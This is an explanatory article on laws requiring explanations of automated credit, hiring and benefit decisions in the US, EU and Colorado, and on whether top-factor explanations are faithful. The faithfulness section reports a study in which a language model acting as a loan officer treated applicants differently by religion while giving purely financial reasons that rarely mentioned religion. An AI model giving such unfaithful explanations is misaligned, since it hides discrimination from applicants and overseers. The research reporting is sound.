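# Explaining automated decisions to the people they affect: legal duties, top-factor explanations, faithfulness and readability

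## What it means to require an explanation for every automated decision

Banks, employers and government agencies increasingly use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, an interview or a benefit. An automated decision is a decision about a person based wholly or largely on a model's output. It is an adverse decision, or "adverse action" in US credit law, if it refuses, withdraws or worsens something for that person.

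Laws and policies in several countries require organizations to explain automated decisions to the people they affect. US lenders have had to give rejected applicants a statement of reasons since the 1970s. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. A Colorado statute will require explanations of consequential decisions from January 1, 2027. However, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which compares these regimes, finds no general right to an explanation in the United States. Organizations usually respond to these duties with a top-factor explanation, a list of the few factors that counted most.

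### From application to refusal

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, describe a loan applicant who is 32, earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her current account. Those three facts are the features, the items of input to the bank's model. What the bank really wants to know is whether she will repay, and nobody can observe that in advance. So a model fitted to the records of earlier borrowers turns her features into an estimated probability of repayment, and a threshold turns the probability into a yes or a no. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, set out this chain formally. In simplified notation:

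approve if *p*(*x*) > *t*, otherwise refuse

Here *x* stands for the feature values on the bank's file, *p* for the model and *t* for the threshold. For example, if the model gives her a 0.74 chance of repaying and the bank lends only above 0.80, the bank refuses her a loan.

The file, the model or the threshold can be at fault. The file may hold an old salary or someone else's court record. The model is an estimate from limited data. The threshold depends on how much risk of default the bank chooses to accept, and a bank with a threshold of 0.70 would have lent to the same woman on the same score. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* that real systems may also combine several models with business rules and blacklists, so a refusal may have nothing to do with the score.

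An explanation can address either the score or the decision. A feature attribution explains the score. It assigns each feature a number for how much that feature contributed to one prediction, usually by comparison with a reference (or baseline), such as a typical approved applicant. If the reference scores 0.84 and the applicant scores 0.10 lower, the gap might divide into −0.08 for account balance, −0.03 for income and +0.01 for age. The bank then puts the one or two largest negative contributions into words, such as "current account balance too low". These contributions don't depend on the threshold, so they would be the same if the threshold were 0.70 and the bank had approved her.

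A counterfactual explanation explains the decision by stating what would have had to differ for it to change. In the example of Günther and colleagues, the bank tells the applicant to raise her balance to $14,000. *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) also treats counterfactuals as explanations of the decision and feature-importance methods as explanations of the predicted score. Many notices therefore contain a small mismatch, because the letter is about a refusal, while SHAP and LIME, the best-known methods for finding the top factors, normally explain a score.

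### Explaining the model and explaining one prediction

The bank could instead describe how its model works in general, by listing the features it uses and saying how much each one affects predictions across all applicants. Researchers call this a global explanation, and they call an explanation of a single prediction a local one. The two can differ. For example, income may matter most overall but have almost nothing to do with why this applicant was turned down.

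Some models can be explained as a whole and for each prediction using the same information. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards agency NIST, gives the example of logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. The coefficients describe how the model works for everyone, and combining them with one applicant's values explains her prediction. A model is called interpretable if its structure is simple enough to show how it reached each prediction, as with logistic regression and small decision trees.

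A large neural network offers no such view, so the bank needs a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method computes after the fact without changing the model, often by altering the inputs and recording how the output changes. Martens and colleagues observe that the bank then runs two complex systems, the model and the program that explains it, and the second can be wrong about the first. Whether lenders need to accept this is disputed. Phillips and colleagues report the common view that interpretable models give up some accuracy, along with computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's reply that in many cases they give up none, and that high-stakes decisions should therefore avoid opaque models. Rudin's position is attractive here because it removes the second program, but a model described as interpretable may not be. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on language-processing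 models, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs checking. Their example is attention, a component of neural networks that some researchers thought revealed the model's reasoning until later tests cast doubt on that.

### What such a rule fixes and what it leaves open

The rule "every prediction must be explained" requires only that some kind of explanation exist for each prediction it covers.

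A few words can change which decisions require an explanation. NIST's August 2020 draft called for evidence or reasons "for all outputs", the National Law Review reported. The final 2021 text has "outputs and/or processes", which general documentation about a system could arguably satisfy. US credit law requires explanations for adverse decisions, so a lender doesn't have to tell an applicant why she got a loan on the terms she asked for. Other rules require an explanation only on request. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, for example, gives affected people the right to obtain one under certain conditions.

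Canada's federal government requires more explanation when the stakes are higher. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as it stood before the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* recorded amendments on June 24, 2025, a department running a system at the lowest of four impact levels only had to publish a general explanation of common results. At the higher levels, it had to give the client an individual explanation with any decision that denied a benefit or service. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies even where an officer makes the final decision. The GDPR's right not to be subject to an automated decision, by contrast, concerns solely automated decisions, so whether it applies can depend heavily on what the human in the process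 actually does.

A model may use hundreds of features, and any limit on how many an explanation lists will hide some of them, so the rule-maker has to decide which may be left out. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes US credit notices as giving no more than four reasons. It adds that neither the statutes nor the regulation properly defines the "principal reasons" a lender must state.

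The right length for an explanation depends on the reader. A developer looking for a fault may want every attribution, while a regulator may want proof of compliance. Martens and colleagues list a raw SHAP output sent to a lay applicant as an example of an incoherent explanation. They also mention that lenders have their own reason to be brief, because a counterfactual with a precise income figure reveals the bank's cut-off.

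If a rule doesn't require records, the explanation also can't be checked a year later. To reproduce it, an auditor needs the feature values from the day of the decision, the version of the model, the threshold and any surrounding rules, the explanation method with its settings, and the reference. Some methods estimate attributions by random sampling, so the auditor also needs the random seed. Martens and colleagues note that two runs with different seeds can yield different sets of important features. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat requires part of this record, since departments must document decisions, keep data traceable and safeguard every released version of proprietary software. For AI agents, which take actions as well as making predictions, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds the instruction the agent acted on, the sources it retrieved and the permission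 it had.

### What the explanation is for

How much these gaps matter depends on what the notice is meant to do for the applicant or the public. Four purposes recur in the literature: to help people improve their position, to help them contest the decision, to correct errors, and to discourage discrimination. These purposes make conflicting demands on the notice.

People who seek to improve their position, which researchers call recourse, accept the decision as correct and prepare for the next application. The applicant with $4,000 might reason that if her salary rises to $55,000, she can save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34 with the $14,000 the bank named. Günther and colleagues point out that she is assuming extra savings or income can never hurt, and that the advice will still hold when she is two years older. With a complicated model, either or both assumptions may be false, and she couldn't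 learn this from the letter. She also couldn't learn from it whether a bigger balance would make her a better risk. Martens and colleagues separate the question "Why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy" because a model can predict well from features that merely accompany the real causes of default.

Contesting a decision, by contrast, starts from the suspicion that it was wrong. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, imagine a job applicant, Kenji, whom the employer would have hired if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. The first counterfactual gives him useful advice, but only the second gives him grounds for complaint, and he cannot change his race. Huang and Grote conclude that the features useful for contesting and those useful for recourse tend not to overlap, so no single counterfactual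 can serve both purposes. They propose letting people test their own counterfactuals against the model a limited number of times, partly because an employer free to choose will send the advice about experience. Supplying every counterfactual in advance is hardly practical, because one has to check combinations of suspect features, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features. For example, a model might reject a woman who is not white, still reject her if either trait alone were different, and accept her only if both were.

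Correcting errors is a narrower task, for which people need the values on file more than a ranking of factors. The stated reason "public records" is of little help to an applicant who does not know that the bank has attached a namesake's court judgment to her application. Freiesleben and colleagues would show people the data behind the decision and let them query the model with corrected values. If the correction flips the result, the bank has to change its decision or reject its own model's result. They are much less hopeful about standard explanations. They prove that even when an explanation conflicts with sound common sense, it shows at most that the model is wrong about some cases similar to the applicant's, and the model may still be right about her.

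A short list of reasons can leave out the entry a person should check. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, construct a case in which a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, though neither adds anything without the other. A past delinquency adds 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A standard attribution method splits the joint effect evenly, 2 points each, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the delinquency and the inquiries. If the credit-use figure is a clerical error, correcting it alone would remove the full 4 points, but the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it. Ranking factors by how much correcting each one alone would lower the score doesn't always work either. If a penalty applies when *either* of two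 factors is bad, and both are, correcting one changes nothing, so this ranking would give neither factor any weight.

The aim of discouraging discrimination has more to do with the lender's conduct than with the applicant's understanding. The idea, which Shanklin and colleagues trace to the legislative history of the US rules, is that creditors are less likely to discriminate if they know they must explain themselves. This could work even if few applicants read their notices closely, but it cannot work if the lender may give an innocuous reason in place of the real one.

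### Faithfulness and plausibility

All of these purposes therefore depend on the explanation being true, which cannot be checked by counting how many predictions were explained. A bank that prints "current account balance too low" on every refusal has explained 100 percent of its adverse decisions, whether or not that was the reason. Phillips and colleagues treat having an explanation as one requirement, "independent of whether the explanation is correct, informative, or intelligible", and the explanation's accuracy as another. An accurate model does not guarantee accurate explanations, since a correct prediction can come with a wrong account of how the model reached it.

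The standard terms for this come from Jacovi and Goldberg, who drew together earlier usage. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did for a given input. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation sounds to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give that judge, because an obviously absurd one would at least make the judge suspicious.

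*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) reports a case of this in lending. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 language model from Anthropic, acted as a loan officer on synthetic applications. Two applications had the same financial details and differed only in one sentence about the applicant's religion. The model rejected one and approved the other. It explained the rejection by calling the debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern, but explained the approval by saying that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither explanation gave religion as a reason, although it was the only difference between the applications. A reader who saw only one of the explanations would find it acceptable.

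One such pair is weak evidence, because a language model can answer the same question differently on two tries. When the comparison was repeated across 2,500 applications, the model approved the versions with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the responses where the decision flipped.

Asking people whether an explanation seems right would not have exposed this. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgment measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. An unfaithful explanation can even improve users' decisions. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights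 and would make better decisions, although the highlights had no connection to what the model did. Their follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites newer findings that language models' explanations of their own answers often persuade people even when the answers are wrong.

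Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Any explanation shorter than the model loses something, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect strict faithfulness to remain unachievable and ask for measures of when an explanation is faithful *enough* for its use. Shanklin and colleagues add that nobody can apply such a measure before deciding what the explanation means. "Current account balance too low" might mean that a higher balance would have raised the score, that the balance was enough to cause a rejection regardless of the rest of the application, or that it accounts for the largest share of the gap between this applicant and an approved one. For the same model, one of these claims can be true and the others false.

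## The reasons a US lender must give

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a civil rights law from the 1970s, requires US lenders to explain a refusal. Congress passed it to remedy discrimination against women and later extended it to race, religion, age and several other grounds, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an article from the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy organization. Congress added the duty to give reasons in 1976. A lender that takes adverse action must send the applicant a written statement of its specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get one. It must do the same for existing customers if it closes their account, worsens their terms or refuses them a higher limit.

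The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, collected the official reasons for this duty in a 2022 policy circular, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions*. The Senate report on the 1976 amendments called the notice "a strong and necessary adjunct to the antidiscrimination purpose of the legislation". It also described a broader need to educate consumers. People who knew why a lender had refused them could improve their credit standing, or correct the lender if it had acted on "misinformation or inadequate information". The report also predicted "a beneficial competitive effect on the credit marketplace", presumably because an applicant who knows the reason can look for a lender with different criteria. These passages cover recourse, error correction and the prevention of discrimination, but not contesting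 a decision that rests on correct data.

### What counts as a reason

Regulation B, which the CFPB has administered since 2011, sets out the details. Under section 1002.9, a lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. Its reasons must be specific and include the "principal reason(s)" for the decision. It is not enough to say that the applicant did not meet the lender's internal standards or did not reach the passing score. The bank that refused a loan because a score of 0.74 was below its threshold of 0.80 therefore has to name the factors behind the score.

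The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official comments on the regulation, sets no fixed number of reasons. It treats the familiar limit of four as advice, saying that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

The reasons must also "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" by the lender. If the lender uses a credit scoring system, it may list only factors that the system scored, and it may not leave out any principal reason. This holds even if the applicant can't see what the factor has to do with repaying a loan, as with the comments' example of "age of automobile". Replacing that factor with a reason that sounds more sensible, such as "insufficient assets", would break the rule.

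However, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" where "too short a period of residence" would be clearer. Most people can guess that the period was too short, but they can't tell from "number of credit accounts" whether the lender objected to too many or too few. A lender that has computed attributions knows the direction of each factor's effect but need not disclose it, which makes it harder for applicants to improve their position before they reapply.

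Other comments cover systems with several stages. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then turns her down, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed, even if the score used some of the same factors. If her score falls in a gray band and the officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from both stages. If a lender refuses her automatically on a ground such as bankruptcy, it must disclose that specific ground. A lender that had enough information to decide can't give an incomplete application as the reason.

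A lender that used SHAP on the score to explain every refusal would therefore send false reasons to all applicants turned down by a rule or a loan officer.

### How a lender may choose the reasons

A traditional credit scoring system, or scorecard, awards points for each factor and adds them up. The comments describe two acceptable ways to pick reasons from such a system. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for a group of other applicants:

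shortfall on a factor = group's average points − applicant's points

The lender lists the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below a comparison group. That group can be all applicants, or only those whose total score was at or slightly above the passing score.

The lender's choice of comparison group can change the reasons it gives. Suppose a lender scores four factors, approves anyone with at least 170 points and gives two reasons in each denial notice. An applicant with 130 points is denied.

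| Factor | Applicant's points | Average just above the passing score | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 55 | 60 | 5 | 80 | 25 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 45 | 25 | 50 | 30 |
| Income | 40 | 45 | 5 | 50 | 10 |
| Time at address | 15 | 22 | 7 | 23 | 8 |
| Total | 130 | 172 | 42 | 203 | 73 |

The applicant's principal reasons are length of credit history and time at address if the lender compares her with people who only just passed. If it compares her with all applicants, payment history replaces time at address. Both notices would comply, but only the second would draw her attention to her late payments.

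The advantage of comparing an applicant with people who only just passed is that it takes the passing score into account. If the lender raised that score, the comparison group would change and the reasons might change too. Comparing the applicant with all applicants gives the same reasons whatever the passing score is, so it explains the applicant's score more than the lender's decision.

The comments also accept any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either comparison, but they don't define the phrase. A lender using a scorecard could at least run the methods side by side and count how often the lists match. This isn't possible with a neural network, because no factor has points of its own, and the effect of income on the prediction may depend on debts, age of accounts and many other features. The lender has to divide the prediction among the features before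 it can rank them, for instance by using the Shapley values on which SHAP relies. The two official examples therefore offer little guidance for the models that are hardest to explain.

### Credit-score factors and the sample form

A refused applicant may also receive a second list of reasons. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), which governs the reports that credit bureaus sell, applies when someone takes adverse action based at least partly on such a report. If the decision-maker used a credit score, it must disclose the score and the "key factors" that lowered it. The statute defines these as "all relevant elements or reasons adversely affecting the credit score", listed in order of importance (quoted in CFPB, 2024). The list can normally include no more than four factors, or five if one is the number of recent credit inquiries. The FCRA's notice duties also apply to employers, landlords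 and insurers who use these reports.

Under ECOA, a lender that refuses a loan because a credit report showed unpaid debts has to give those debts as a reason. Disclosing that it obtained the report isn't enough, and key factors don't count as reasons.

The separation makes sense because the two lists can explain different calculations. An applicant might have a good credit score but too little income for the loan she wants. The first key factor might be her recent inquiries, which took a few points off her score, while the lender's principal reason is her income. Both lists would be accurate, but she gets them together, and if she mistakes the key factors for the lender's reasons, she will try to fix the wrong problem.

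Unlike Regulation B, the FCRA requires the factors to appear in order of their effect on the score. However, its definition of key factors gives no method for measuring that effect.

Regulation B comes with sample forms for notices, including a checklist of common reasons and a space for others. According to the commentary on the forms, a lender whose true reason isn't listed must change the form or write that reason in. It doesn't comply by "simply checking the closest identifiable factor listed". For example, a lender that considers only references from banks should write "insufficient bank references" instead of the form's "insufficient credit references".

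### The CFPB's circulars on complex algorithms

Regulation B makes no exception for complicated models, and the CFPB explained what this means for lenders in two circulars. Circular 2022-03, issued in May 2022, covers algorithms so complex that a lender can't accurately identify its reasons for refusing someone. The CFPB concluded that the notice duty applies regardless of the technology, so lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. A lender also can't defend itself by saying that it doesn't understand its own methods.

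The CFPB's Circular 2023-03, released in September 2023, addresses how specific a reason must be. Some models use data that applicants would never expect, such as where they shop. In one of the CFPB's examples, an algorithm rejects an applicant because of her profession. The lender probably could not lawfully give "insufficient projected income" as the reason, even if it believed her profession implied low future earnings. A lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of her shopping could probably not just write "purchasing history" and would likely have to disclose details such as the type of shop, its location or the goods she bought.

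The shopping example has a real precedent. In a 2008 complaint, the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the lender CompuCredit had limited customers' credit lines because they used businesses such as pawn shops and night clubs.

Because lenders need not explain how a factor counted toward a refusal, the CFPB also considers it more important that they name a surprising factor exactly.

On May 12, 2025, the CFPB withdrew both circulars along with 65 other guidance documents. The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) gives three reasons. The agency now wants to issue guidance only where it is necessary and reduces compliance burdens. It is cutting back enforcement, so it needs less guidance. It also believes that nobody has relied on these documents in a way that would justify keeping them. The CFPB calls the withdrawal "not necessarily final",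 but says that in the meantime it will not prioritize pursuing companies that depart from the withdrawn guidance.

The notice gives no specific reason for withdrawing the two circulars. Its general objection is that much of the guidance went beyond the statutes, but The Regulatory Review's *What Does the CFPB's Mass Guidance Withdrawal Mean?* (2025) finds that it addresses the reasoning of at most one document, in a single sentence of a footnote. NCLC (2025) concludes that the statutes, regulations and official comments remain in force, and that lawyers can still use the circulars' arguments. NCLC represents consumers' interests, so one would expect it to read the withdrawal narrowly. But the notice supports its view that the regulation and comments remain in force, since neither Regulation B nor its comments are on the list of withdrawn documents.

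Losing the two circulars therefore changes little in law. Circulars never bound lenders, and these two mostly quoted rules that do. For example, the ban on simply ticking the closest reason listed is in the commentary on the forms. Enforcement may weaken more. State attorneys general, bank regulators and the Federal Trade Commission can still act, but the agency that writes the rules has announced that it will enforce less. Lenders have also lost the worked examples about professions and shopping, which showed how the word "specific" applies to modern data.

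### The 2026 amendments

The CFPB published a more contested change to Regulation B on April 22, 2026, which took effect on July 21. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, lists changes to the rules on discrimination by effect, the discouragement of applicants, and special credit programs for disadvantaged groups. NCLC confirms that section 1002.9 did not change, so lenders owe applicants the same reasons as before.

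An amendment to Regulation B has narrowed the challenges an applicant can base on those reasons. The regulation used to recognize the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking practice could be illegal if it fell more heavily on a protected group and the lender had no adequate business justification. Someone refused for "length of residence" might have argued that this factor excluded applicants of her national origin at a higher rate than others, whatever the lender intended. Under the amended regulation, ECOA does not include this test. Using a neutral factor now violates Regulation B only if the lender designed or applied it as a stand-in for a protected characteristic, intending to favor or disadvantage people on that basis.

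Claims based on effects remain possible under the Fair Housing Act for home loans, and under some state laws. Where those laws don't apply, an accurate notice can still reveal that a lender uses a dubious factor, but this is less likely to support a legal claim, so the notice is a weaker deterrent to discrimination.

Two lawsuits seek to undo the changes. The National Fair Housing Alliance filed one in Washington, D.C. (*Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2026). The National Urban League and an association of community developers brought the other in Massachusetts. Rouzer (2026) announced that suit on October 29 in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. If the plaintiffs win, the effects test could return, but the notice duty would not change.

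A separate rule of May 1, 2026 makes stated reasons harder to study. Lenders to small businesses were due to report data on their applications, including reasons for denial, but the new rule dropped those reasons, according to *12 CFR Part 1002*, the CFPB's summary of Regulation B. With thousands of reported reasons, a regulator could have checked whether a lender gives every refused business the same one, which a single business can't tell from its own refusal.

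### Accuracy without a test

An examiner reviewing the notice that lists length of credit history and time at address can easily check that the model used both factors and that the applicant's values were correct. But to establish that they were the *principal* reasons, she has to rank all the factors, which requires a method and a comparison group. Payment history is a principal reason if she compares the applicant with all applicants, but it ties for last place if she compares the applicant with those who only just passed. The ban on leaving out a principal reason therefore has no definite meaning until somebody chooses a method, and Regulation B leaves that choice to the lender. The comments don't require the lender to use the same method for every applicant or to tell the applicant which one it used.

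The lender also has to decide what counts as one factor. Suppose each of a model's ten spending features lowers an applicant's score by 2 points, and a missed payment lowers it by 15. If the lender groups the spending features, spending is the largest factor, at 20 points. If it lists them separately, the missed payment comes first, and at most three of the spending features fit in a four-reason notice. Yet "purchasing history" is the sort of label that the CFPB considered too vague. A lender that follows the advice on both length and specificity may therefore hide the largest influence on the decision.

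An endnote to the 2022 circular came closest of these texts to setting a test of accuracy. In it, the CFPB warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, and that this may be impossible for less interpretable models. The CFPB did not specify how to validate an explanation or how much error to allow, and it withdrew the endnote with the rest of the circular.

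## Explanation rights in the European Union, US states and elsewhere

A US lender must give or offer its reasons to everyone it refuses, but under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, the person mostly has to ask. The GDPR covers far more than credit, so the same provisions apply to banks, phone companies and employers. For years, lawyers disagreed about whether it entitles people to learn why a particular decision went against them.

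### The GDPR and the dispute over a right to explanation

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. An organization can make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes them, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision, but the article doesn't mention an explanation.

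Article 15, on the right of access, lets anyone ask an organization what data it holds about them and what it does with the data. If the organization makes the kind of decision described in Article 22, paragraph 1(h) requires its answer to include "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences for the person. Under Article 12, the answer must be concise, intelligible and in "clear and plain language". The organization normally has a month to send it.

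"Logic involved" can mean how a system works in general or how it reached one result. Goodman and Flaxman wrote in 2016 that the GDPR would create a "right to explanation". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi answered in 2017 that no such right exists. They pointed out that the regulation mentions an explanation of an individual decision only in recital 71, part of its non-binding preamble, and that the European Parliament had tried and failed to include one in the binding text. They also relied on Articles 13 and 14, which list what an organization must tell people around the time it obtains their data. Those articles use the same phrase, and because there is usually no decision to explain at that point, they argued that it can only refer to the system in general. If it means the same in Article 15, a refused applicant gets only a global explanation, with no account of her own case.

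Selbst and Powles replied in the same year that information is "meaningful" only if it helps the person use her rights, including the right to contest the decision. A general description of a scoring system rarely does that. A person can also make a request under Article 15 after the decision, when there is something specific to explain.

### A refused phone contract

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the question on February 27, 2025. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract for €10 a month because of insufficient credit standing. The operator had relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency, which had given the customer a score that it said was based on certain social and demographic data. An Austrian court held in a final decision that the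 agency had breached the GDPR because it had neither provided meaningful information about the logic of its assessment nor properly justified withholding it. When the customer tried to enforce that decision, a court in Vienna asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to disclose.

The Court had already held, in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it. The agency's score could therefore count as a decision even though the operator refused the contract.

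The Court ruled that the agency must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets the person understand which of her data it used and how. She is therefore entitled to an explanation of her own result, much as Selbst and Powles had argued.

The ruling requires an explanation to be both faithful and intelligible. Sending the customer the algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. The full judgment also rules out a detailed account of every step. A scoring formula with forty coefficients, for example, would be perfectly faithful, since anyone with the customer's data could recompute the score from it, but most customers couldn't tell which entry had lowered their score. A readable sentence about a factor that the formula ignores would also fail, because it wouldn't describe the procedure "actually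 applied".

The Court suggested that one appropriate way to provide both could be to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. Suppose an agency gives a customer 540 points, and two more years at her address would have added 30. A US notice might list only "length of residence", while this explanation would also give her the direction and size of the effect. It resembles a counterfactual explanation. The Court offered it only as an option and did not settle which variations a company should report, so Huang and Grote's worry about employers who choose their own counterfactuals also applies here. According to the press release, the explanation must enable the person to challenge the decision, but a company that reports only harmless variations gives her little to challenge.

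Explaining a decision is also harder when one company produces the score and another sets the threshold. The agency can say that the score would have been 570, but only the phone operator knows whether 570 would have been enough. Under SCHUFA, the score counts as the decision, so the agency can arguably comply by explaining the score alone, and the customer still won't know what it would have taken to get the contract.

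Under the Court of Justice's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on each side and decides how much the person may see. National law may not deny access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is at stake. The authority or court could compare the material with the explanation, but it receives the material only if the company claims secrecy and the customer persists. A Vienna court referred the questions in the case in February 2022, so the referral to the Court of Justice alone took three years.

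The judgment lists "verification of the accuracy of the information provided" among its subjects, but the Court's summary of its ruling contains no test of accuracy that a customer or a judge could apply. US credit law also lacks one.

### The AI Act's separate right

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems, creates a second right to an explanation. It applies when an organization takes a decision on the basis of output from a high-risk AI system listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes systems for credit scoring, hiring, education and access to public benefits. Critical infrastructure systems are also listed there, but Article 86 excludes them. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. On request, the organization must give her "clear and meaningful explanations"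 of the system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken".

Article 86 is wider than the GDPR in that it applies even if a human made the decision with the system's help. It also covers the decision as well as the score. But it places the duty on the "deployer", the organization that uses the system. A phone operator that only buys a finished score may not count as the deployer, and the agency that runs the system didn't refuse the contract, so a case like the Austrian one could fall outside Article 86. The article also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it will probably be used mainly for decisions in which a human takes a real part.

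It is unclear when the Article 86 right starts to apply. It was due to apply from August 2, 2026, along with most of the Act. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for those in Annex III and to August 2, 2028 for others. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so postponing them doesn't obviously postpone the right. However, the right covers only high-risk systems, and the provision that classifies systems as high-risk is in the same chapter as the duties. If that provision starts only in December 2027, no system is legally high-risk before then, and applicants cannot rely on Article 86. Until then, the GDPR is the safer basis for a request.

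In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR, replacing the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organizations may make them. A company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. The change would make automated decisions easier to justify but has little to do with how a company must explain them. The existing wording applies unless the Parliament and the Council adopt the proposal.

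### Colorado's new law

In 2024 Colorado passed what the legal blog Byte Back (2026) calls the first comprehensive state AI law in the US, but repealed it before it took effect. On May 14, 2026, the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the new Act omits the earlier law's duty of reasonable care, risk-management programs and impact assessments, and concentrates on transparency about adverse outcomes. Notices of adverse outcomes are therefore more important than they would have been under the earlier law, because the new Act does not require organizations to assess a system's effects in advance.

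The Act applies if a system's output "materially influences" a decision about lending, housing, hiring, education, health care, insurance or public benefits. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, but need not decide it alone. Adverse outcomes include refusals and materially worse terms, such as a larger deposit.

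The Act left the details to the state's Attorney General. The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* of August 11, 2026 specify in much more detail than the EU texts what a notice must contain. Within thirty days of an adverse decision, an organization must send a disclosure that specifically states the "principal reason(s)", a phrase also used in US credit law.

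The draft does not require explanations to be very specific. "Internal standards or policies" is too vague, but "credit score and length of employment" and "health condition information" are specific enough. In a sample letter, a school tells a student that she will get aid for half her tuition and none for room and board because of her income, the financial information in her bank statements and her high school grades. She can guess that better grades would have helped, but she can't tell whether her income was considered too high or whether something in the bank statements worried the school.

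The draft has stricter rules for inferences and scores. If an employer's system rejected someone because it inferred her socioeconomic status from her job history and location, the notice must disclose the inference and the data behind it. If a principal reason was a score, the notice must disclose the score too. In the draft's example, a landlord charges a tenant double the usual deposit, and the notice must disclose that she scored 82 out of 100 for predicted property damage, based on her rental history and credit score. US lenders have to name the factors behind a score instead. From the sample wording, the Colorado tenant would learn her score and what it was based on, but not whether her rental history or credit score counted more, or what score would have meant a normal deposit.

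The draft handles hard cut-offs better. If a single item led to automatic denial, such as a credit score of 580 or a three-year-old felony conviction, the notice must name it. A homebuyer refused help with closing costs would learn that her income is above the program's $75,000 limit. She can then check that against her pay slips and see exactly what would have changed the decision. If the problem was missing information, the notice must list what the organization still needs.

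The notice must accurately describe the decision, the system's role in it and the principal reasons. An organization also violates the Act if it can't explain how the system influenced the decision or used the person's data, or can't accurately explain the principal reasons. The law firm Fisher Phillips concluded that a tool would be unusable for employment decisions in Colorado if its vendor couldn't produce the principal reasons behind an individual output. The draft thus takes nearly the same position on jobs and housing that the CFPB took on lenders in its withdrawn 2022 circular. Like Regulation B, it doesn't prescribe a ranking method, so a vendor can run any post-hoc method and call the top results the principal reasons without showing that another method would produce the same ones.

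The language duties are longer but mostly just as hard to test. A notice must use plain, straightforward language, avoid technical and legal jargon, and take account of the recipient's vulnerabilities. It must be in the language the organization normally uses with the recipient, and it must be readable on a small screen. Printed notices sent by post need type of at least 12 points. An inspector can measure type size, but the draft sets no reading level.

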